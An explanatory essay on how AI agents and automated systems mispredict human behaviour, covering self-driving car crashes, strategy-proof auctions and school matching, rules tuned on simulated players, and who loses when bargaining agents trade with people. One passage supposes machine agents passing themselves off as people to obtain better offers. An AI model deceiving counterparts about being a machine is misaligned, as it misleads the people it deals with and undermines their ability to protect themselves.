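On 14 February 2016, one of Google's self-driving cars hit a public bus in Mountain View, California. Crowe (2016), in *Google Self-Driving Car Caused its First Accident*, quotes the accident report that Google filed with the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. The car had moved to the right-hand side of a wide lane to turn right, but stopped because sandbags around a storm drain blocked its path. When the light turned green, it let a few cars pass and then began to move back towards the centre of the lane as the bus approached from behind.

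The car's test driver saw the bus in the mirror but believed it would stop or slow down. About three seconds later, the car touched the side of the bus. The car was moving at less than 2 miles an hour and the bus at about 15.

The accident report describes only what the test driver expected. Google said the car had also predicted the bus would yield, according to the Associated Press article *DMV: Google Self-Driving Car Hits Bus During Test Run*.

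Google's car and its test driver both predicted that the bus driver would be courteous. The test driver thought the bus would slow down "to allow us to merge into the traffic", which would have helped the car and gained the bus driver only a lower risk of a collision. A bus driver who saw the car pulling out might have braked out of self-interest, but Google suggested that this one probably assumed the car would stay where it was. If so, driving on was sensible. The situation has two equilibria, one in which the bus yields and the car goes, and one in which the car waits and the bus goes. The two sides seem to have been following different ones.

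The human test driver also expected the bus to yield, so the mistake wasn't peculiar to machines. By the compliance calculation, waiting would still have been the better choice. If pulling out at once saves the people in the car ten seconds and a collision delays them by two hours, pulling out saves them time on average only if the bus yields at least about 99.9 percent of the time. This leaves out the losses to everyone else. The bus had 15 passengers, according to the campaign group Consumer Watchdog. None of them was hurt, but they had to get off and wait for another bus.

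Google changed its software to expect buses and other large vehicles to yield less often, according to the Associated Press' *Video shows Google self-driving car hit bus* (2016). This is the right kind of correction, because how often drivers yield is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between buses and cars. But expecting everyone to yield less would create other dangers, as a more recent crash shows.

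On 8 April 2025, an empty robotaxi made by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, collided with a car in Las Vegas. The robotaxi expected the car to pull out in front of it, so it slowed down and steered to the right. Instead, the car stopped to let it pass, according to the trade publication Carrier Management (2025). Nobody was injured, but Zoox recalled the software on 270 vehicles. In its filing with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029*, 2025), Zoox blamed an "inaccurately confident prediction" that can occur at speeds above 40 miles an hour, when another vehicle creeps out of a driveway and then halts. The software expected the other driver to be less courteous, or less cautious, than they were.

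A case from 2026 looks more like Google's but is harder to classify. In May, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, whose automated cars had been in 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, one of which allegedly caused a minor injury. The agency's *ODI Resume* (2026) describes cars changing lanes into the path of other vehicles and raises the possibility of "inappropriate assertiveness". Avride recalled the software on 223 vehicles in August. Its filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (NHTSA, 2026), says the software could change lanes "with high confidence" without properly yielding.

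Avride's software may have predicted that other drivers would brake for its cars, but this isn't in either document. It may also have failed to detect the other vehicles or misjudged the gap. Some of the crashes were with stationary objects, so wrong predictions about other drivers can't explain them. To find out whether the software expected too much of people, an investigator would need to know what it predicted the other driver would do when the car began each lane change.

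## Checking rules designed for users who always choose well

An agent that designs an auction or a school admissions scheme has to predict how hundreds of people will use it, and it usually can't change the rules for anyone who misunderstands them. Some rules work well for people only if they realise that honesty is in their interest. Others look good because the designer tested them on simulated people who choose better than real people do.

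### When honesty pays but people don't see it

In a second-price auction, each bidder submits one secret bid. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose Anna values a painting at 40 dollars, and Ben is the only other bidder. The table shows what she gains from three possible bids.

| Anna's bid | Ben bids 30 | Ben bids 38 | Ben bids 45 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
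| 40 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 50 | 10 | 2 | −5 |

Bidding 40 does at least as well as the alternatives in every column. The same is true for any other bids, because Anna's bid affects only whether she wins, and Ben's bid sets the price she pays. Bidding truthfully is therefore always a best response, which makes the auction strategy-proof.

*Designing Simple Mechanisms* (Li, 2024) describes a 1987 experiment by Kagel and colleagues that tested whether people bid honestly, as a designer who assumes people always choose well would expect. Participants knew what a virtual prize was worth to them in cash, and they bid in 30 consecutive auctions. If everyone had bid honestly, the price would always have equalled the second-highest value. It did in no more than 20 percent of auctions, and prices were still far off after 30 rounds.

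Li suggests that people are tempted to bid above their value to improve their chance of winning. This can hurt the other bidder too. Suppose Ben values the painting at 45 and bids 45, while Anna, who values it at 40, bids 50. She wins, pays 45 and loses 5. If she had bid 40, Ben would have won at a price of 40 and gained 5. Her overbid therefore leaves each bidder 5 worse off and the seller 5 better off. The net loss is 5, because the painting goes to the person who values it less. Li acknowledges that a designer might profit from a complicated rule that confuses people.

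Strategy-proof schemes for matching people to jobs have the same trouble. In the scheme that matches American medical graduates to their first jobs, applicants rank the jobs they want, and a computer applies to their first choices for them. Each employer provisionally holds the applicants it ranks highest and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choice and compete on equal terms with anyone that employer already holds. This procedure, called deferred acceptance, continues until there are no more rejections. A rejection never hurts an applicant's chances elsewhere, so there is no reason to put a safe job first. (Allowances for couples weaken this slightly, but an applicant has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being able to gain from a false ranking.)

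The programme advises applicants to rank jobs in their true order of preference, but according to Li, 17 percent of applicants in a survey said they hadn't. When researchers had recent applicants use the same algorithm in an experiment with real rewards, 23 percent submitted false rankings. Some applicants to degree courses in Israel and Hungary ranked a course without a scholarship above the same course with one, although the scholarship was worth thousands of euros.

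Someone who falsely ranks the scholarship second loses money only if they would have won it by ranking it first. The share of people who misreport will therefore be higher than the share who lose by it, and a designer needs to know both.

Applicants can also submit a false ranking because they distrust the assurance that honest ranking is safe. Their distrust may be reasonable if they have learned from earlier assurances that were false. The medical scheme once told applicants that they could safely rank jobs honestly, but this was untrue under the algorithm it then used. Google made a similar mistake about its early advertising auctions.

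### Making the safe choice obvious

In a rising-price auction, the price starts low and each bidder decides when to drop out for good. The last bidder left wins and pays the current price. Choosing when to quit is equivalent to choosing a bid, so in theory the result should be the same as in the second-price auction. But in the 1987 experiment, the price matched the second-highest value in 76 percent of rising-price auctions, and participants soon learned to bid honestly.

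According to Li, Anna no longer has to compare bids case by case, as the table does, or think about what Ben might do. Suppose the price has reached 30. If she quits, she gets nothing. If she stays in, planning to leave at 40, the worst outcome is also that she gets nothing. Once the price reaches 41, quitting still gives her nothing, and staying can only lose her money.

Li turns this into a general test. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if, at every point where a person might first depart from the honest strategy, the worst outcome of staying honest is at least as good as the best outcome of departing. The sealed auction fails this test because the worst result of bidding 40 is a gain of 0, while the best result of bidding 50 is a gain of 40, which happens if Ben bids nothing. To see that bidding 50 is no better, Anna has to notice that a bid of 40 would have won at the same price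 in that case.

The US Federal Communications Commission used such a design in a 2017 auction of radio spectrum, part of which paid television stations to give up their broadcasting rights. The commission made each station an offer and lowered it in steps, and at each step the station could quit and keep its rights. To work out which stations could share a channel, the commission had to account for up to 3,000 stations and 2.7 million possible conflicts between them. Station owners only had to quit when the offer fell below what their rights were worth, and didn't need to understand the commission's calculations. An AI agent could use the same approach when its calculations are too complicated for users to check.

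Such designs aren't always available. If an auction must give the item to whoever values it most and charge only the winner, the rising-price format is the only one that passes Li's test. The test also covers only one difficulty, and Li discusses two others: planning one's own later moves and working out what other people believe.

### Whether simpler rules also help AI participants

People increasingly send agents to act for them. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested whether agents that can calculate still need simple rules. They ran auctions using four models, with three bidders who each valued the item at between 0 and 49 dollars. The table shows the average gap between the models' bids and those values. In the rising-price auction, a model's bid is the price at which it quit.

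| | Sealed bids | Rising price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |

The rising price helped all four models. (Claude's average error in the sealed auction was small because errors of about 2 dollars in both directions offset each other.) But the models mostly bid too low, whereas people tend to bid too high. Many of the models' written plans aimed to bid a little under the value to keep a profit, which would suit an auction in which the winner pays their own bid.

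A short explanation also helped. Adding to the prompt that a bid determines whether the bidder wins, not what they pay, cut the average size of the error in sealed bids from 3.20 to 1.95 dollars. A prompt to think about what the other bidders would do raised it from 3.16 to 3.93 dollars. In a school-matching task that used deferred acceptance, the models put 4.2 percent of pairs of schools in the wrong order, and a reminder that a rejection only sends the application on to the next school cut this to 0.2 percent.

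The evidence on a simpler matching format is less clear. Deferred acceptance has an obviously strategy-proof version only for certain priority orders, and in that version students mostly answer yes-or-no questions about one school at a time. The models got 0 to 8 percent of these decisions wrong. A wrong answer to one question isn't comparable to a misplaced pair in a full ranking, so the experiment doesn't show whether the format reduced mistakes.

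These are older models, chosen because they still made mistakes. Zhu, Shah and Parkes also tested more capable ones, which already bid close to their values and so had little to gain. A simple format is still an easy precaution for a designer who can't know which agents people will send.

The models' explanations did not reliably show whether the help had worked. Bids improved after the reminder about winning and paying, but none of the 600 plans the models then wrote repeated the reminder's point. Prompting the models to consider the worst case made them write about it far more often but had no detectable effect on their bids overall. Designers should therefore judge an interface by what agents do with it rather than by what they write about it.

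### How strategic families gain from sincere ones

From 1999 to 2005, Boston assigned more than 75,000 students to public schools under a rule that wasn't strategy-proof. Each school first admitted children who had ranked it first, in an order of priority set by the district. Any places left over went to children who had ranked it second, and so on. A child who missed their first choice could then lose a place at their second choice to a child with lower priority who had ranked it first.

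*Leveling the Playing Field* (Pathak and Sönmez, 2008) gives an example with three schools that have one place each. Call the schools A, B and C, and the children Maya, Leo and Sam. Maya likes B best, then A. Leo likes B best, then C. Sam likes A best, then B. From highest to lowest, the priority order is Leo, Maya, Sam at A and Sam, Leo, Maya at B.

If everyone ranks honestly, Sam gets A, Leo gets B, and Maya gets C, her last choice. Maya's parents expect this and put A first. She has priority over Sam there, so she gets the place. Sam then turns to B, where he has the highest priority, but Leo already has the only place, so Sam gets C.

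Under deferred acceptance, Sam could still have claimed his place at B after losing A.

| | Boston's rule, with Sam's parents sincere | Deferred acceptance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maya | Second choice | Second choice |
| Leo | First choice | Second choice |
| Sam | Third choice | Second choice |

All three places are full in both columns, but Boston's rule moves Leo up one choice and Sam down one.

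Pathak and Sönmez show that, in general, the equilibria of Boston's rule are the outcomes we would expect if sincere families lost their priority to strategic ones at every school except their own first choice. Strategic families do at least as well as under deferred acceptance if they settle on the equilibrium that suits them best. Some sincere families may also gain, at the expense of other sincere families who ranked the same school lower. A sincere family that learns to play strategically does at least as well as before, but the other strategic families would rather it didn't learn.

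A designer who assumed that every family was strategic would wrongly expect them all to welcome a switch from Boston's rule to deferred acceptance, because under that assumption the switch would leave every family at least as well off. In Boston, the leader of a parents' group of about 180 members, which met before admissions to discuss tactics, spoke against the change. The group advised parents who put a popular school first to choose a less popular one as a safe second choice. Other parents didn't know this or didn't act on it. Nearly 20 percent of students listed two oversubscribed schools as their top two, and 27 percent of those students, or about 5 percent of all students, got no school on their list.

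Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues found that many of the students without a place could have got into a school they listed by using a different strategy. This fairness argument helped persuade the city to adopt deferred acceptance in 2005.

But sincere families don't always lose under Boston's rule. In *Playing on a Level Field*, Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020) studied large districts with coarse priorities, where many children share the same priority. In these districts, many sincere students can prefer Boston's rule while many strategic ones prefer deferred acceptance, or the other way round. Some groups may even benefit from being sincere if others know they are. A city therefore has to check who gains and loses under each rule with its own schools and priorities.

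### Rules tuned on simulated people

Boston's rule was simple enough to analyse by hand. An AI designer can search through far more complicated rules by testing each one on simulated users, but the result then depends on how the simulated users behave.

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, ran the clearest test of this. Four players played a ten-round game. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three received 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 each, depending on the group. Each player chose how many coins to pay into a shared fund, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6. A rule then divided the fund among the players.

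The researchers recorded people playing and trained neural networks to imitate how these players contributed and voted. They then used reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error, to find a rule that would win the most votes from these imitators. The resulting rule paid players largely according to what share of their own coins they had contributed, and gave almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half.

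New participants preferred it to three standard rules. It won 66.2 percent of votes against an equal split, 60.8 percent against a rule that gave each player 1.6 times their own contribution, and 54.5 percent against one that paid strictly by the share of coins contributed. But in the most unequal groups, it won only 47.4 percent against that last rule, which is not significantly different from a tie.

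People who design rules can misjudge other people too. Sixty-one former players trained for about an hour as referees who divided the fund, and they earned £2 per vote. When 244 new participants played under both the AI's rule and one of these referees, 63.3 percent voted for the AI's rule. The referees had responded less than the AI's rule did to how much each player contributed.

Koster and colleagues then trained a rival rule in the same way, except that the simulated players learned to maximise their own earnings. Another 736 people played ten rounds under each rule, and 57.2 percent voted for the rule trained on imitations of people.

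When players started with unequal amounts, the rival rule paid out mainly to the three poorer ones. The richest player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off, including the poorer players the rule had favoured. For example, if the players receive 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins and all contribute everything, the fund grows to 25.6. Giving all of it to the poorer players would earn them 8.5 each, but only while the richest player keeps contributing for nothing. If that player stops, the other three can invest only their own 6 coins, which grow to 9.6, or 3.2 each. A rule that gave the richest player just their 10 coins back would leave 5.2 for each of the others. The lost surplus is therefore 6 coins a round, all of it from the poorer players, because the richest player has 10 either way.

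When participants started with equal amounts, the two rules did about equally well, and the rule trained on imitations won 47.9 percent of votes. If each of the five levels of inequality had about the same number of participants, that rule must have won roughly 60 percent of the votes in the unequal groups.

The rival rule's failure is a little puzzling, because simulated players who cared only about coins should also stop contributing to a fund that didn't repay them. An earlier experiment by the same researchers may partly explain it. Under the rule that returned 1.6 coins for every coin contributed, players earned the most by contributing everything, but the richest players contributed less when the others were poorer. Simulated players who maximised earnings would have contributed everything regardless, so a designer who relied on them would have expected too much from the rich.

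Training on payoff maximisers can still work. In *The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022), simulated players gradually learned to increase their own earnings in a similar game with unequal starting amounts. The rule trained on them also raised the earnings of groups of real people above those under several standard rules. It was designed to maximise total earnings, which directly favoured keeping the richest player contributing. That incentive is weaker in a rule designed to win votes when three of the four voters are poorer. The researchers collected data from 236 groups but removed 39 percent of the responses because participants had dropped out. They also didn't test a rule trained on imitations of people, so the experiment can't show which kind of training works better.

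Later work has mostly used imitations without repeating the comparison. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained a planner to divide a common pool among four players. Each player could return some of what they received, and whatever they returned grew by 40 percent. If players kept too much, the pool ran dry. The best of three standard rules gave each player a share in proportion to what they had last returned. In groups of real people, the planner produced about 150 percent more surplus than that rule and left the players less unequal.

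That proportional rule kept the pool going to the last round in 60 percent of games, but never with all four players still taking part. The planner kept it going in 65 percent, and in more than half of those games all four players were still taking part. It often cut players off, but only briefly. The researchers also worked out a simpler rule they could explain that imitated the planner, and players liked it better.

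The planner succeeded largely because the simulated players behaved almost exactly like the real ones. None of its rivals had trained on payoff maximisers, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse a planner trained that way would have done. *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023) doesn't show this either. Its planner, trained in simulation, recommended who should be connected to whom in a cooperation game. Groups of paid participants finished with 77.7 percent cooperation under the planner, compared with 42.8 percent when the connections were fixed.

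Other projects have been tested only in simulation. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) extends such planners to larger networks of simulated players. The AI Economist, an earlier project, set taxes for simulated workers who gathered materials and built houses. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep mechanism design*, report that it arrived at a well-known formula for the best tax rates and that its workers learned to shift income between tax years. They warn that such results are only as valid as the model of the people. Simulated workers who never misread a tax table provide little evidence of how people who sometimes do would behave.

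### Scoring rules that people misread

Banks, employers and universities use scores to decide whom to accept, and people try to raise their scores. The designer of a score may assume that people will do this as efficiently as possible. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) worked out what happens when people misjudge how much each part of the score counts.

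Suppose an applicant has 40 points for their CV and 60 for their cover letter. The CV counts for 78 percent of the score and the letter for 22 percent, so the applicant starts with 44.4. They need 70 and have ten hours to improve the two parts. The first four hours spent on either part add 5 points each to that part, the next four add 2.5 each, and any further hours add 1 each. The best plan is eight hours on the CV and two on the letter, which brings the score to exactly 70. Someone who underrates the CV and spends six hours on it and four on the letter reaches only 68.3 and fails. Spending all ten hours on the CV also falls short, at 69.4.

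People can also make mistakes without falling short in this way. Some do nothing because they wrongly think they have already passed, or that they have no chance. Others work hard to pass a threshold they had already passed, and their wasted effort won't show up in the firm's acceptance figures.

In the model, effort raises a person's score but doesn't change whether they are qualified. When people are bad at raising their scores, the firm may gain or lose, depending on whether their errors keep out unqualified or qualified people. In the invented figures below, the firm gains 1 from accepting a qualified person and loses 1 from accepting an unqualified one.

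| | Qualified people accepted | Unqualified people accepted | Firm's gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone responds perfectly | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Errors keep out 20 qualified and 10 unqualified | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Errors keep out 10 qualified and 20 unqualified | 50 | 20 | 30 |

In general, if the firm keeps the same rule, it loses from people's errors when

(gain per qualified person) × (qualified people kept out) > (cost per unqualified person) × (unqualified people kept out)

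In the last row of the table the firm gains, but 10 qualified people still miss out.

People's errors can't help them when the rule stays the same, because a perfect response is by definition at least as good for them. But a firm that knows about the errors may choose a different rule, which may leave people better off. Suppose being accepted is worth 10 to someone. Under a rule designed for perfect responders, they might need effort worth 4 to pass, which leaves them with 6. Under a rule designed for people who misdirect their effort, they might pass without trying and keep all 10. In one of Ebrahimi and colleagues' simulations, people as a whole were better off for this reason. The firm did worse than it would have with perfect responders, even though it knew about the errors, but it would have done no better by ignoring them.

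The researchers also asked 100 people to advise a family member on how to spend ten hours improving a college application. Each participant saw a chart showing how much each part of the application counted.

| | Participants | Gave an optimal answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two parts, similar weights | 27 | 21 |
| Four parts, similar weights | 25 | 14 |
| Two parts, unequal weights | 24 | 5 |
| Four parts, unequal weights | 24 | 1 |

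When the weights were unequal, people spent too little time on the most important part, averaging 2.1 hours too few with two parts and 4.1 hours too few with four. They spent too much time on the least important part. Everyone saw a complete and truthful explanation of the score, so publishing the weights evidently isn't enough to make people respond well.

The contrast between similar and unequal weights is less striking than it looks. With two similar parts, any split that gave neither part more than six hours counted as optimal, but with two unequal parts only one split did. Someone who guessed a fairly even split would have passed the first test and failed the second. The average shortfall in hours is therefore better evidence than the number of optimal answers that people misjudge the weights. Participants also earned an hourly rate whatever they answered, so they had less reason to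 think hard than real applicants do.

### Testing a new rule

A designer can find many of these problems before a rule affects anyone. The easiest test is to simulate the rule with users who choose perfectly, then replace a growing share of them with users who make known human mistakes. In a school scheme, a fifth of the simulated families might submit false rankings, in line with the evidence from medical graduates. If the rule isn't strategy-proof, some should rank honestly even when doing so loses them a place. In a shared fund, the simulated rich players could contribute less when others are poor. If a small share of errors ruins the results, the designer can tell that the rule is fragile without testing it on real people.

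Language models can stand in for some of these users only for limited purposes. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, compared five models with published results from human auctions. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash made larger errors when winners paid their own bid than when they paid the second-highest bid, as people do. Rising prices also reduced their errors wherever there were enough data to tell. But their errors differed from people's in size, and often in direction.

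GPT-5 mini, whose ultimatum offers were far too low for people, bid almost exactly as theory prescribes, so its bids couldn't show which sealed-bid format people would find harder. A small Llama model made large errors but ranked the formats in the wrong order. If a model ranks some familiar rules correctly, a designer can use its simulations to guess which of two rules people will find easier, but not to estimate how much people will lose.

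The next test should use participants who can earn or lose real money. The experimenter should tell each participant what every outcome is worth to them, as Kagel and colleagues did, because otherwise nobody can tell an honest ranking from a false one. If real users will face the rule only once, as most families do with a school scheme, their first attempt matters most, and good results after 30 rounds would be weak evidence that the rule works for them. Participants should also start from different positions. If Koster and colleagues had tested only groups with equal amounts, they would have found nothing wrong with the rule trained on payoff maximisers. A much smaller experiment would not have been convincing either, because a margin of 57 to 43 among 100 people could easily be due to chance.

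People who drop out should be counted separately. Balaguer and colleagues' experiment lost 39 percent of its responses. When losses are that high, the people who leave may be the ones who found the rule confusing or unfair, and excluding them would then make the rule look better than it is.

Finally, the designer should report the results separately for different groups of users. In a hypothetical example, 120 families apply for a city's 100 nursery places, and a test shows that 40 rank nurseries strategically while 80 rank them honestly.

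| | Current rule | Strategy-proof rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Places filled | 100 | 100 |
| Strategic families with a place | 39 of 40 | 33 of 40 |
| Honest families with a place | 61 of 80 | 67 of 80 |

The total is the same under both rules, but under the current one an honest family is about ten times as likely as a strategic one to go without a place. The groups to compare depend on the rule. They would be richer and poorer players for a shared fund, and qualified and unqualified applicants for a scoring rule. The designer should choose the groups before seeing the results, because afterwards it is easy to find a grouping that makes a bad rule look fair.

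## Working out who pays when people and agents mix

Under the acceptance schedule used earlier for the ultimatum game, an agent that offers 30 instead of 40 costs its principal 4.5 dollars on average and the person on the other side 15.5. When some of the people on the other side send agents of their own, the losses can also fall on someone whose agent accepts anything, or on someone who no longer gets an offer.

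### Five groups to count

An auditor who wants to know who pays can fill in one row for each of five groups.

| Group | Loss to count | Data needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human counterparts | What they would have got in the comparison case, minus what they got | Every offer and answer, and how often people accept other offers |
| The agent's principal | The same, for the principal | The same log, and what each deal was worth to the principal |
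| People represented by weaker agents | What a stronger agent would have got them, minus what theirs did | Which model acted for whom, and reruns with the models swapped |
| People with no agent | Deals they used to get and no longer do | Who traded before the agents arrived, who trades now, and on what terms |
| Third parties | Costs of deals, or of failed deals, in which they had no part | Who depends on the deal, and what failure or delay costs them |

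The auditor first has to choose a comparison case, because different cases can give very different answers. Comparing the agent with a calibrated one, as in the earlier sections, measures the loss from a wrong belief about people. To measure the loss from letting agents into a market at all, the auditor needs to compare it with the same market without them.

Each person should appear in only one row per deal. Someone who bargains directly with the agent counts as a human counterpart, even though they also have no agent. The fourth row is for people the agent never deals with, such as a small supplier whose customer now takes bids only from other software. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), some institutions will admit only agents, where agents are faster or cheaper than people.

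The hardest figure to get is what people would have accepted. If an agent only offers 20, the firm can learn from its log how many people refuse 20, but not how many would accept 40. The firm can find out by making a higher offer to a small random sample, perhaps one supplier in twenty. Weaker agents are easier to study than people because two agents can negotiate the same deal again with one of them replaced, while a person would remember the first attempt.

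Third parties appear in nobody's log. The passengers on the bus that Google's car hit, for example, had no say in either driver's decision.

If nobody outside the deals was affected, the changes in the first four rows should add up to the change in total surplus. If they don't, the auditor has left somebody out or counted somebody twice.

### When most of the market accepts anything

Suppose a share m of responders are machines that accept any positive offer on behalf of the people who sent them. The rest are people who answer for themselves, and 95 percent of them accept an offer of 40, 75 percent accept 30, 50 percent accept 20 and 20 percent accept 10. The proposer's agent knows these proportions but can't tell which responders are machines, so it makes everyone the same offer.

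An offer of 40 leaves the principal 60 whenever the responder accepts. All the machines accept it, and so do 95 percent of the people, so it earns

60 × (m + 0.95(1 − m)) = 57 + 3m

on average. An offer of 30 earns

70 × (m + 0.75(1 − m)) = 52.5 + 17.5m

and is the better choice when

52.5 + 17.5m > 57 + 3m, or m > 4.5/14.5 ≈ 0.31

The same calculation for the lower offers gives thresholds of about 56 and 69 percent.

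| Share of machines | Best offer | A person gets | A machine's user gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 31% | 40 | 38 | 40 |
| 31% to 56% | 30 | 22.5 | 30 |
| 56% to 69% | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Above 69% | 10 | 2 | 10 |

The people haven't changed, and the agent predicts their behavior correctly. It offers less because the machines make low offers profitable, and a person who would have refused such an offer from anyone ends up without a deal. Measured against a calibrated agent, the person loses nothing, because this agent is calibrated. The loss appears only when this market is compared with one in which nobody had sent a machine to negotiate for them.

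If 60 of 100 responders are machines, the best offer is 20, whereas 100 people answering for themselves would be offered 40. The next table compares the two offers to the same 100 responders.

| | Offer of 40 | Offer of 20 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Principal | 5,880 | 6,400 | +520 |
| 40 people answering for themselves | 1,520 | 400 | −1,120 |
| 60 people represented by machines | 2,400 | 1,200 | −1,200 |
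| Total | 9,800 | 8,000 | −1,800 |

The principal's gain of 520 dollars costs the other two groups 2,320. The difference of 1,800 is the value lost from the 18 extra deals that people refuse. If each of those deals would also have saved a downstream customer 5 dollars, third parties lose another 90.

The imbalance is much worse near a threshold. With 35 machines in 100, lowering the offer from 40 to 30 earns the principal about $58 in total and costs the responders about $1,360.

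(The table stops at 10 because the schedule does. An agent free to offer 1 dollar, which every machine and no person accepts, would earn 99m. That overtakes an offer of 20 once m passes 68 percent, so the agent would skip 10 altogether and people would get nothing.)

Each responder has a financial reason to send a machine. When the offer is 20, someone who sends a machine gets 20, while someone who answers in person gets 10 on average, because the machine never refuses. But every machine raises m, and if enough people send one, the offer falls for every responder. In a market of 100 people, they get 38 each if they all answer in person and at most 10 each if they all send machines.

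Measuring outcomes in money also makes the machines look better than they are. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a person with an α of 0.5 values an offer of 20 dollars out of 100 at 20 − 0.5 × 60 = −10, and so would refuse it. A machine that accepts the offer for them makes them 20 dollars richer but, by their own preferences, worse off.

How soon any of this matters depends on m. Anthropic thinks dealings between agents could plausibly outnumber those involving people before anyone understands how to make them go well. But we can't infer much about a particular market from an overall count. A firm that buys from 200 local workshops needs to know how many of them use an agent.

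### Agents that can spot people, and machines that refuse

If the proposer's agent could recognise people, it would offer them 40 and the machines 10 or less. People would get their 38 back whatever the value of m. The principal would earn more too, and the machines' users would lose money.

Imperfect recognition can still help most people. Suppose 60 percent of responders are machines and a test identifies people and machines correctly nine times in ten. Of the responders it labels as people, 14 percent are machines, well below the 31 percent threshold, so the agent offers everyone in that group 40. Of those it labels as machines, 93 percent are machines, so the agent offers that group 10. A person then averages 34.4 instead of 10. But the one person in ten whom the test mislabels averages only 2, and probably never learns why.

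The arrangement gives machines a reason to pass as people, since a machine that does gets 40. If enough of them succeed, the label becomes unreliable and the offer falls again. So people would need a way to prove that they are people, beyond any test the proposer runs on them.

The other assumption, that machines accept any offer, fits some models. GPT-4o accepted $1 out of $100 in every run of an experiment described earlier. But the assumption fits GPT-5.4 badly, which rejected more than a third of 30-point offers in the three-stage bargaining game.

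If the machines refuse anything below 40, an offer of 30 earns only 52.5(1 − m), and 40 stays the best offer however many machines there are. If they refuse anything below 50, only people accept an offer of 40, so it earns 57(1 − m), while everybody accepts an offer of 50, which earns 50. The agent should then offer 50 once m passes 12 percent, and people get 50 instead of an average of 38 without changing their own behavior. Machines that refuse low offers can therefore help the people in the same market. But a developer who trains a bargaining agent to close as many deals as possible will produce one that accepts low offers.

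### When each side overrates the other

People also have beliefs about machines. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) tested these beliefs with the guessing contest in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*. Seventy-two students played in groups of three for a prize of £3, first against other students and later against ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. They guessed 29 on average against people and 23 against the models. The share who guessed 0 rose from 4.2 percent against people to 15.3 percent against the models.

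Of the 11 students who guessed 0 against the models, six said they thought a language model would reason its way to 0. Another four said they expected the models to cooperate by all choosing 0 and sharing the prize. That is an odd expectation in a contest, but it doesn't overestimate the models' selfishness.

The evidence for the drop in the average is weaker than the evidence for the rise in zeros. Every student played against people before playing against the models, so some may have had longer to think about the game. This was most likely to matter in one session, where students played the matching game against people before anything else. Without that session, the gap shrinks from 6 points to 4.1 and could be due to chance. Zeros were still about three times as common against the models, but with 54 students this difference also falls short of the usual standard of significance.

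The students were wrong about their opponents, since both models guessed 50. They lost no money by this mistake, because any guess below 50 won. In a group of three, one player always beats two opponents who make the same guess by guessing lower than they do. A student who expected the models to reason perfectly and one who expected them to make some mistakes, as another undergraduate might, both earned £3.

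If the machines also overrate people, as Llama 4 Maverick seemed to, everyone guesses close to 0, sees the others do the same, and concludes that they were right. The prize is fixed, so the group as a whole loses nothing. A researcher who looked only at the guesses would report that people and machines had both reached the equilibrium.

In bargaining, the outcome depends on what each side infers from the other's rationality. Suppose a supplier and a firm's agent each demand a share, and both get nothing if the shares add up to more than 100%. Each reasons that the other would rather take 30% than nothing, so each demands 70% and both get nothing.

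The supplier might instead believe that the agent has worked out the lowest price she could live with and will never move. She then accepts 20 from an agent that would have gone to 40. The agent had overestimated her too, but her mistake makes its prediction correct. She loses 20 dollars to the agent's side, and no surplus is lost overall. Because she never refused an offer, an auditor who counts failed deals will find nothing wrong.

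This problem is worse in shared projects. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, two cooperators get 65 each and two defectors get 35 each. Suppose a person and an agent would each cooperate if they trusted the other to, but each assumes the other is rational and selfish. Both defect and together get 60 less than if they had cooperated. Each also has new evidence for the belief that led them to defect.

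### People with the weaker agent

The best measurement so far for the third row of the audit is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (April 2026). In short interviews, 69 Anthropic employees told a Claude model what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee then got $100 and an agent, and the agents traded on Slack without asking anyone for approval.

The company ran the same market four times. In the run whose deals the employees carried out, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, and the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two of the other runs, each person's agent had an even chance of using the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

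The same item sold for $2.68 more when Opus was the seller and for $2.45 less when Opus was the buyer. The average price was about $20, so a person with the weaker agent lost roughly an eighth of the price, whether buying or selling. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku sold it.

A difference in price only transfers money between buyer and seller. But people with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Some of the deals that Haiku users missed may have gone to Opus users instead, and others may not have happened at all, which would be lost surplus. We can't tell from prices alone how many were of each kind.

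Participants hardly noticed the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of the mixed runs and Haiku in the other. Seventeen preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that chance could easily produce. Perhaps two or three dollars on a second-hand bike is too little to notice, and people might notice a difference of an eighth of their salary.

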